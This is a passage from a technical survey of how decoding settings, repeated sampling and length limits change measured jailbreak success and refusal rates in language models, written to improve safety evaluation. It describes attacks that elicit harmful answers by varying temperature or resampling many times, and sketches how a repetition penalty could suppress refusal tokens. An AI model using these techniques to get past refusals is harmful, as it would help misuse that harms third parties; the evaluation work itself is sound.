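The flip rate also depends on how many responses a tester draws per request. Suppose each response has a 5% chance of being harmful. The average harmful rate is 5% however many responses the tester draws, but the chance that a request gets mixed labels is 23% with five responses and 64% with 20. Flip rates from studies that drew different numbers of responses therefore can't be compared directly. Larsen's overall range of 18% to 28% comes from 20 responses per request, while the figures in the table above come from five.

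Prasad and Pal conclude that sampling is a larger risk than quantization. But for someone who asks once, the risk is the average, which often changed little. The flip rate shows how many requests can get both kinds of answer, which matters more for someone who can ask repeatedly. A high flip rate also makes a small difference between two systems' averages harder to distinguish from noise.

Quantizing to 4 bits left ASR unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of the nine before quantization, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also computed an index of whether quantization and temperature together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two did not systematically amplify each other. This is compatible with the strong interaction in *TempQuant*, because that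 came from rounding to 3 bits and from mathematics problems.

Researchers can also rerun their main result under other decoding settings. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies how refusals change when an engine compresses the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the engine doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. The main experiments used greedy decoding, and the researchers then retested four models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 with three seeds each. In all 12 runs, the share of decisions that compression flipped stayed within 5 points of the greedy figure, and each model kept its place in the overall pattern. This is good evidence that greedy decoding did not create the effect in those models. Agreement within 5 points is close enough to confirm a collapse in refusals, but not a gain of 3 points.

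### Which requests and models are sensitive

Borderline requests produced most of the instability in Larsen's data. The study used keywords to sort the requests by topic and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Requests with obvious warning words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable, and requests of several sentences tended to be less stable, but both correlations were weak.

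A flip rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests. Much of the instability in this study concerned whether to reproduce copyrighted text, which is a different decision from whether to help build a weapon. A benchmark without copyright requests could give a much lower flip rate for the same models at the same temperature.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts numbers on the idea of a borderline case, although for reward models, which score responses instead of writing them. When a reward model compares two responses, the margin m is the difference between their scores. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, the chance that the preference flips is

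P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at one σ and 2.3% at two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a margin below two σ.

The formula worked less well for language-model judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of comparisons would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of three to five σ. A model that answers harmful requests also writes text token by token, so it might flip on requests that look far from the boundary. The refusal lead on the first token is probably an imperfect guide to which requests are at risk.

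The effect of temperature on average safety also varies between models. In *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became less safe as the temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests where all five responses were safe (a stricter measure than a single-response rate) fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models based on Llama were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while those based on Mistral showed no clear difference.

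The effect of temperature also depends on the wording of the request. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that, in models of that period, raising the temperature alone raised the attack success rate (ASR). When the prompts were also randomly altered, sampling tended to lower the ASR, with a few exceptions. A temperature correction measured on plain requests could therefore have the wrong sign for altered ones.

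Even very high temperatures leave most refusals in place. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that, at temperature 2, seven open models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding.

### Frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small open models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the most capable systems. The largest model that Xie and colleagues retested with greedy decoding had 70 billion parameters, and Larsen's largest had 12 billion. Larsen lists this as a limitation and leaves open whether larger or closed models are steadier.

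The choice of requests can also skew the results. AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so developers can train their models to refuse those exact requests. Many of the requests are also blunt, and a recent model may refuse nearly all of them by such a wide margin that temperature would have almost no effect. The same model could still respond inconsistently to longer or less obviously harmful requests, so a low flip rate on a public set is weak evidence that it is consistent in general. Conversely, a set with many copyright requests could make a model look inconsistent about serious harm when it isn't.

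Outside researchers often can't set the temperature of a hosted model. Xie and colleagues had to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at temperature 1 because the interface allowed no other value. The client used in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, had no setting for temperature or seed. *AgentFairBench* instead estimated the randomness by measuring how often a model repeated its own decisions at known temperatures and comparing this with the repeat rates of the hosted models. The hosted models behaved as if running at temperatures of about 0.85, 0.56 and 0.47, with the lowest figure for the smallest model.

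These estimates assume that temperature affects repetition in a similar way across model families, which the researchers could not check. If the estimates are roughly right, a team that compared the three hosted models at their default settings would be comparing them at different levels of randomness. Researchers could use the same technique on refusals to show how far apart the settings were, though this would not make the settings equal.

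### Top-p and top-k

There is much less evidence on the sampling cut-offs. Jiang and colleagues varied top-p and top-k separately on their two reasoning models and found no significant effect on safety. An earlier study, *SafeDecoding* (2024), tested a defence that changes next-token probabilities during decoding. With the defence on, ASR on the Vicuna model rose slightly as top-p rose, because a higher cut-off let back in some of the harmful tokens whose probability the defence had reduced.

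The two-token example predicts small effects. With top-p at 0.95, the cut-off removes the compliant opening only if the refusal alone has a probability of at least 0.95. The compliant opening then has a probability of at most 0.05, so the cut-off can lower the harmful-response rate for that request by no more than 5 percentage points. On a request where the compliant opening has a probability of at least 0.95, the cut-off can remove the refusal instead and raise the rate by up to the same amount. The two effects partly cancel across a mixed set of requests.

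The limit is 1 − p, so it grows as p falls. At a top-p of 0.8, the change for a single request can reach 20 points, and at 0.5 the two-token example becomes greedy decoding. Top-k has no effect in this example unless k is 1. In a real vocabulary, a top-k of 20 or 40 removes only openings that rank below many others. The cut-off also applies to the many later choices in a real response, so 1 − p limits only the effect on the opening.

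### Penalties and formulaic refusals

A repetition penalty could have a larger effect, because it can change which token ranks first. In symbols, the usual version turns the logit z of a token already used into

z′ = z / θ if z > 0, and z′ = θ · z if z ≤ 0

where θ = 1 means no penalty. For presence and frequency penalties, with n as the number of times the token has appeared, the new logit is

z′ = z − α · [n > 0] − β · n

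where α is the presence penalty, β is the frequency penalty, and the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't.

Refusals are unusually formulaic, which might make them vulnerable to penalties. Howard and colleagues use this regularity to detect a refusal by comparing its first few tokens with a list of known openings. If a penalty applies to one of those tokens, the model may have no equally likely way to begin a refusal.

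Suppose the refusal token "I" has a logit of 20 and a compliant opening has 18.5. At temperature 0.8, the chance of compliance is 13%. If "I" appears in the request and the engine counts prompt tokens, as vLLM does, a repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the refusal token's logit to 18.2 and raises the chance of compliance to 60%. If the logits were 5 and 3.5, the same penalty would raise it only to 21%. This difference is an example of the side effect that Hollows analysed.

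Several things could weaken or reverse this effect. Many tokenizers use different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space, so an "I" in the middle of the request may not count as a repeat. Compliant responses also have stock openings. A harmful answer also tends to reuse words from the request, and penalizing those words could push the model away from answering.

In vLLM, presence and frequency penalties count only generated tokens, so they can't affect the first token of a response. They could matter more for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before the final answer. With a frequency penalty of 0.3, a token that has appeared 40 times in the reasoning has its logit lowered by 12. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B with the same frequency penalty on a competition mathematics problem,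 and found that common tokens eventually became unusable and the text degenerated. If those tokens include the words of a refusal, the model might fail to refuse, or it might produce nonsense that a judge counts as harmless.

All of this is still conjecture. No published experiment appears to have varied only a penalty and counted refusals. Such a test would need only one model, one set of requests and several values of θ, with everything else held fixed. It would be most useful for older and smaller models, because Ginart and colleagues note that recent frontier chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding.

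### Unmatched settings in published tables

Published tables sometimes show results from different settings side by side. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three open models with 50 harmful requests, but did not run all the models under the same settings.

| Setting | Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.6 |
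| Top-k | 40 | 20 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | 1.0 (none) |

The results table lists the models' ASRs side by side. For the original requests, with no attack applied, the ASR based on a search for refusal phrases was 0% for Llama 2, 30% for Vicuna and 8% for Qwen3. Llama 2 and Vicuna had the same nominal settings, so differences in those settings do not explain the gap between them. The 22-point gap between Vicuna and Qwen3 could come from the models, the settings or both.

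The temperature difference alone probably doesn't explain it. In the two-token example, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the probability of compliance by at most about 6 percentage points, whatever the refusal token's lead. The repetition penalty could have a larger effect, as the calculation above shows, but nobody has measured its effect in practice.

The mismatch does little to weaken the paper's own argument, because Nguyen and colleagues mainly compare attacks and judges, and those comparisons use the same decoding settings for a given model. They also list the tested model's configuration among the factors that affect an ASR. The mismatch becomes a problem when a reader uses the table to rank the three models by safety.

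A comparison can also use different requests for each decoding setting. In their main results, Jiang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 93.7% of the time under sampling. The greedy figure comes from all 310 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, but the sampled figure comes from a subset of 60, so the 9-point difference may partly reflect the choice of requests. Scoring the greedy responses on those 60 requests alone would show how much of the difference came from the decoding settings, without generating new text.

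## Counting one response or the worst of many

Two results on the same requests aren't comparable if one counts a single response per request and the other counts the worst of many. The field's best-documented dispute about decoding settings was about this difference. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing only the decoding settings could make safety-trained open models answer harmful requests. They used 49 configurations that varied temperature, top-k and top-p. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that adds text to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

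Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each figure had counted. For every request, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of the 49 configurations, which makes 392. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier judged only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search on the wording of the request and then generated one response under one fixed configuration. The 31% is therefore a single-response rate, while the 89% is very nearly an any-of-392 rate. (It would be exactly that if the classifier had judged all 392 responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that this raises the rate only modestly.)

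The 89% is still informative by itself, because it means that someone who could change the settings and ask 392 times would get at least one response that the classifier counted as harmful for about nine requests in ten. But the gap between 89% and 31% can't show which method works better, because GCG had one chance per request and the other method had 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, which would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 versions succeeded, taken from the 500 its search produced for that request.

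### How a small chance adds up

Suppose each response to a request has probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. A single response is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all K responses are harmless with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Responses drawn (K) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
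| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 34% |
| 49 | 4.8% | 39% | 92% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 60% | 99% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% |

If p is 1%, the model refuses or otherwise fails to help 99 times out of 100, yet the any-of-K rate is about 60% at 90 responses and 98% at 392. Just 37 responses would match GCG's 31%. The model and the request are the same in every row.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each refusal to choose the next wording. The formula also applies to one request at a time, so putting a test set's average p into it usually gives the wrong answer. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always produce a harmful response and the other 80 never do, the single-response rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. If each of the 100 requests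 has a 20% chance of producing a harmful response, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

For a given average failure probability, the any-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same probability and lowest when each request either always fails or never does, because the first few percentage points raise the rate most. Increasing a request's failure probability from 0 to 5% adds 92 percentage points to its chance of failing at least once in 49 tries, while increasing it from 80% to 85% adds practically nothing.

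### What temperature does to the two rates

Under greedy decoding, the model either always complies with a given request or always refuses it. With sampling, it may comply on some tries and refuse on others, which can raise the any-of-K rate (the share of requests it complies with at least once in K tries) without changing the average compliance rate. In this example, the model leans towards complying with 20 of the 100 requests and refusing the other 80.

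| Decoding | Chance of harm, 20 requests | Chance of harm, 80 requests | Single-response rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Sampled | 80% | 5% | 20% | 93.5% |

The changes cancel out in the average, as they did for the mirrored pair of requests. But the 20 requests will still fail at least once in 49 tries, and now most of the other 80 will too.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the original study on Llama 2. They drew 49 responses per request under each configuration, about 240,000 per model, to measure the effect of repeating a request without changing the configuration. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, since the original study had stopped at 1. On the 13B model, the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p, even though the single-response rate stayed near 20% under most configurations.

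They describe this as a rise in the entropy of the per-request probabilities, meaning that the probabilities took a wider range of values instead of clustering near zero. This doesn't have to increase the variance, which falls from 0.16 to 0.09 in the example above because the probabilities move closer to their average. If temperature had instead pushed more of the probabilities to 0 or 1 without changing their average, the any-of-49 rate would have fallen.

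Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the configuration itself didn't raise the ASR, and that the increase came from combining varied output with scoring only the best of many attempts. This explanation fits the 13B model, but it fits Llama 2 7B Chat less well. That model's single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so part of the increase would affect people who ask only once. Even for the 13B model, the settings made a large difference to anyone who could ask 49 times.

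Somewhat newer models behave much the same way. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 unmodified harmful requests to four open models and drew up to 1,000 responses to each. The models included two with extra defences, a Llama 3 with "circuit breakers" and the Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

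| Model | Single response, temperature 0 | Single response, 0.7 | Single response, 1 | Any of 1,000, 0.7 | Any of 1,000, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to turn back | 0% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the single-response rate by at most one point, but raised the any-of-1,000 rate by 4 to 10 points for three of the four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the any-of-1,000 rate peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the responses became incoherent.

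The number of responses therefore affects how much a temperature mismatch can distort a comparison. Suppose a protection does nothing, and a team samples from the unprotected model but decodes the protected one greedily. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a single-response test would correctly show no difference, but an any-of-49 test would show the ASR falling from 93.5% to 20% entirely because of the settings.

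### Repeating the request without an attack

The same arithmetic applies to the baseline for measuring an attack. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts at each request but tried the unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. In the original study, the best attack reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

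The 83% shows that a single-response baseline is far too low for an any-of-50 attack. It doesn't prove that those attacks achieve nothing, because the rerun used a different judge and it is hard to know how much of the text at temperature 2 was usable. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten about political activities and found only one where a compliant answer would clearly have broken the usage policy the request was supposed to test.

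Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular tool for running open models. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each and scored the responses with three judges.

| Judge | One response per request | Any of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

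The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a stock refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated that about 42% of requests had a real success, close to the language model's 50%.

The same small probability of harm could produce both a 0% rate with one response per request and a 50% rate with 100. If every request had a 0.7% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, half of them would fail at least once in 100 tries, and a test of 50 single responses would have a 70% chance of showing no failures. Real requests vary, so 0.7% isn't an estimate for this model, but the calculation shows how little can be ruled out by finding no failures in 50 responses.

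Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, which accumulate in the same way as harmful responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would count 39.5% of requests as failures after 50 harmless responses to each, and 63% after 100. Beyer and colleagues asked people to check responses that their judge had labelled harmful. The checkers confirmed 59% of those from greedy decoding, and 54% of those that were the only flagged response among all the samples for a request. The any-of-50 rates still held up fairly well, because most of the requests counted as failures had several flagged responses, which were unlikely to all be mistakes.

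### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B: DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, and one that repeatedly rewrites the request. In the original set-up, DeepInception got one response per request, while the rewriting attack got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the revised set-up, each attack could use at most five responses.

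| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attempts may not explain the whole change, because the revision also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one. Each rewrite builds on the previous one, so a single search may get stuck where five would not. The researchers also ran each set-up only once, on 50 requests.

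DeepInception's result is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If each of the 50 requests had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses to each would give a rate of 85%. The measured rate was 66%, which suggests that the chances differed widely between requests and that some were close to zero.

The number of responses counted can also change which model ranks as safer. When Beyer and colleagues applied GCG to Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma looked safer when they counted one response per request (25% against 32%) and less safe when they counted the worst of 50 (73% against 65%). With 100 requests, gaps of 7 or 8 points could partly be chance. But such a reversal can happen even when both models have the same settings and number of responses, because one model may fail often on a few requests while the other fails occasionally on many.

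Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the requests' probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then for large K

any-of-K rate ≈ 1 − C · K⁻ᵃ, where C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The smaller a is, the more requests have probabilities close to zero, and the more slowly the rate approaches 100%. With a at 0.4 and b at 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average probability is 9.1% and the any-of-100 rate is a little over 73%. If every request had a probability of 9.1%, it would be 99.99%.

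In experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse on one attempt than an attack based on a trained model, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. At 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%. A ranking based on one response per request would have been accurate for someone who asks once, but not for someone who automates the process.

These experiments also showed why testers shouldn't estimate the any-of-1,000 rate by measuring each request's failure rate, p, over 100 attempts and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ with K = 1,000. This estimate was off by 12 percentage points on average, because the formula gives a request with no failures in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever failing. A request with a 0.5% chance of failing on each attempt has about a 60% chance of no failures in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. Fitting the beta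 distribution to the same data cut the average error to 1.7 points.

### Which rate to use

The single-response rate is the right measure for estimating how much harmful text a system will produce in ordinary use. Multiplying it by the number of harmful requests gives the expected number of harmful responses, even if the probability of a harmful response varies between requests. This total is the relevant measure when each response does a small amount of harm that adds up, as with insults.

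The any-of-K rate is the right measure for a persistent user who needs only one working answer. Feng and colleagues argue that it is the more realistic measure of risk at large K, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. Their argument is strong for open models, which people can run on their own machines without limits. For a hosted service, the right K depends on how many times someone can ask before they run out of money or the provider blocks the account. The user must also be able to recognize the harmful answer among the others. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a scoring model picked it out, but a person who needs technical instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

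Fixing a hosted model at temperature 0 would remove most of the benefit of repeating the same request, but a persistent user can change the wording instead. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the most successful version of an attack misses some vulnerable requests that other versions expose. A developer who fixes only the failures counted in the headline rate could therefore miss others. An any-of-K rate based on repeated identical requests likewise measures only part of what a persistent user can achieve.

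For the most serious harms, the number of attempts by one user may matter less than the number of requests from all users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider n different requests, each answered once, where request i has probability pᵢ of a harmful response. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%, but a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities directly and extrapolate from the ten highest in a small test. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are precise enough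 to warn of a problem but much too coarse to compare two similar guard layers.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) instead measure reliability in *The Great Pretender*, counting an attack as successful only if all of k verdicts are harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The decline disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from inconsistency in the judge and is weak evidence of how reliably the model fails. They also found no consistent effect of the tested model's temperature and concluded that researchers don't need to report it. That advice rests on very few requests, only ten in some tests, and should not be applied to any-of-K rates, which depend heavily on temperature.

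The choice of K also changes how effective a protection appears. Suppose a guard layer cuts the chance of a harmful response from 2% to 1% on every request.

| Responses counted | ASR without the guard | ASR with the guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% | 24.1 points |
| 392 | 99.96% | 98.1% | 1.9 points |

The guard looks most useful at 50 responses. At 392, it still prevents half of all harmful responses but looks almost worthless, because nearly every request fails with or without it. A team that chose K after seeing the results could make the same guard look impressive or useless.

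Researchers can avoid relying on one value of K by recording how many responses to each request were harmful. If c of n responses were harmful, the chance that K of them picked at random include at least one harmful response is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Feng and colleagues note that this estimator, which comes from research on code generation, works only when K is no larger than n. For a request with one harmful response among 49, it gives 2% for a single response and 16% for any of eight. Averaging over all requests gives the single-response rate and every any-of-K rate up to K = n from the same set of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues had to generate new responses for their reanalysis because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

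## Length limits and the judge's own settings

The label on a response depends on how much of it the judge reads and how many responses a tester draws. A length limit can cut off a response after an opening warning but before the harmful content, or after it starts to comply but before it turns back to a refusal. It can also stop a reasoning model before it has written any answer.

A shorter length limit makes a model look safer under some judges but not others. The table compares a judge that searches for stock refusal phrases with one that looks for harmful content. Each response in the table switches from refusing to complying, or the reverse, after the short limit but before the long one.

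| Response | Phrase search, short limit | Phrase search, long limit | Content judge, short limit | Content judge, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a general warning, then complies | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Agrees to help, then refuses | Harmful | Harmless | Depends on the judge | Harmless |
| Refuses, then complies | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

Using the same limit in both arms doesn't always solve the problem, because an intervention can interact with the limit. Suppose a baseline model complies at once with 30 of 100 harmful requests, and a fine-tuned version complies with the same 30 but writes 150 tokens of warnings first. When a content judge scores the outputs, the ASR falls from 30% to 0% with a limit of 128 tokens but doesn't change with a limit of 512.

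### HarmBench and the number of tokens

In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) varied the number of tokens that models of that period generated and scored the responses with the phrase searches then in common use. The choice of length changed the ASR by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so Mazeika and colleagues called comparisons between those papers effectively meaningless.

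Chouldechova and colleagues report that the ASR fell as the model produced more tokens, and they suggest that the judge's error rate varies with response length. A judge that searches for refusal phrases can produce this effect. Under greedy decoding, which HarmBench uses, a longer response begins with the same tokens as the shorter one, so any refusal phrase in the shorter version remains, and the extra text may add another. If the search covers the whole response, a higher limit can therefore lower the ASR or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

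Mazeika and colleagues responded by fixing the length at 512 tokens and training a classifier to replace the phrase search. They compared several judges' labels with human labels and tested the judges on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy on responses that refuse, then comply |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 70% | 45% |
| Llama Guard | 67% | 51% |
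| GPT-4 with written instructions | 88% | 89% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 93% | 96% |

The classifier should be less sensitive to the length limit, because a refusal phrase no longer determines the label. It still can't label harmful text that the limit cut off.

### A fixed length or the full response

There is still no agreed standard for length limits. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, note that some researchers fix the number of tokens the tested model generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. The same number of tokens can mean a different amount of text in each case, because models divide text into tokens differently. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the full response, up to the token that marks its end, because users of a chat service normally receive the whole answer.

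Their argument is persuasive when the goal is to estimate the risk to users. A fixed limit makes the procedure easier to repeat, but it cuts more from long answers than from short ones, so if a safety fine-tune changes the usual length of an answer, the limit removes a different share of the text in each arm. Full responses take more compute to generate, though, and some never end, as when the quantized model that Athmaram and colleagues studied got stuck in loops. Testers still need a limit, but they can set it high and report how many responses in each arm reached it.

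*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) shows how much truncation can affect a judge. The study compared small chat models with their 4-bit copies, using greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens. In one test, where Kaya fixed the opening of each reply in advance, 85% of the replies from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B reached the limit. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had written them, and compared these labels with those of a 14-billion-parameter judge. The labels differed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of replies that ended on their own.

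Many of the truncated replies began with something like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they started to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained the harmful content, while Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to provide it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harm in 21.1% of replies and Kaya in 38.3%, partly because of this difference in definition. HarmBench's criteria count clear attempts to do what was asked as harmful, but exclude very short or vague ones. A reply cut off as it starts to comply could fall under either rule.

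Truncation distorted the measured level of harm more than it distorted the difference between the original and quantized models. When Kaya raised the limit from 128 to 384 tokens on a fixed set of 150 requests, the estimated increase in harmful replies from quantizing Qwen2.5-3B rose from 4.0 points to 6.0. In another test, quantizing Llama-3.2-3B reduced compliance by 10.7 points at both limits. The limit cut off replies from both versions, and quantization probably did little to change where the harmful part began. Fine-tuning a model to open with warnings would delay the harmful part, so the limit could cut it from the fine-tuned model's replies more often than from the original's.

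Length also matters for a guard layer that checks a response while the model is still writing it. *TRACE* (2026) tests such detectors. Each additional stretch of text gives a detector another chance to cross its alarm threshold, so it can catch more harmful responses but also flag more harmless ones. On one test set, S-Eval, most of the false alarms were in the longest fifth of the harmless responses. A test with a low length limit could therefore underestimate how often the guard will interrupt ordinary users.

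### Reasoning budgets

A low limit is riskier with reasoning models, because they may use thousands of tokens on reasoning before they start answering. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) measured the effect in two reasoning models at temperature 1, as part of a study of decisions by groups of AI agents.

| Model | Token limit | Valid answers | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | 4,098 | 3.8% | 99.5% |
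| OpenThinker3-7B | 32,768 | 55.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,098 | 13.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32,768 | 91.3% | 93.2% |

OpenThinker's rate of unsafe choices fell by 29 points when the length limit was raised. Qwen's fell by only 7, even though almost all its answers were now valid, so the decisions that the lower limit had cut off were mostly unsafe. The high rates at the lower limit suggest that the strict scoring counted most responses without a valid answer as unsafe. In a test of harmful requests, a content judge would probably count an unfinished chain of reasoning as harmless. The same length limit could then make the same model look safe in one evaluation and unsafe in another. Counting unfinished responses separately avoids this problem.

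A reasoning budget works differently from a hard limit, because the model stops reasoning early but still writes an answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether such a budget changes refusals. They sampled eight reasoning traces per request from each of four open models, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from every cut. For each cut, they measured disagreement among the answers as

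4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that refuse. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 even when only the first 20% of the reasoning remained. If every cut had the same split, a value of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the answers agreed. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

An earlier study, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), argued that the decision can form anywhere in the reasoning, and found that for some requests to distilled models, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. The two studies are fairly consistent if the early reasoning matters most. Ri and colleagues could predict the final outcome from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, but with a balanced accuracy of only 76% to 88%, so the next few sentences could still decide the outcome for a substantial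 number of requests.

Switching reasoning off has a larger effect than shortening it. Ri and colleagues drew 32 responses per request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority label differed between the two settings for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. That difference is large compared with many reported safety gains. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved consistently on both kinds of request.

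Longer reasoning may not consistently make a model safer or less safe. Jiang and colleagues compared the default reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with no reasoning, short reasoning and extended reasoning. All three alternatives were safer than the default, and no reasoning was the safest. They suggest that extended reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice an unsafe line of thought. But when Ri and colleagues forced their newer models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, the outcomes mostly stayed the same. Testers therefore have no general rule to correct for unequal reasoning budgets and have to give both arms the same budget. The test also needs harmless requests, because switching reasoning off could lower the attack success rate just by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

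### The judge's temperature

The judge's own temperature matters too, because above 0 the judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate this with ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and three are borderline, each with a 50% chance of being judged harmful. The ASR can range from 70% to 100%, depending only on the judge's random draws.

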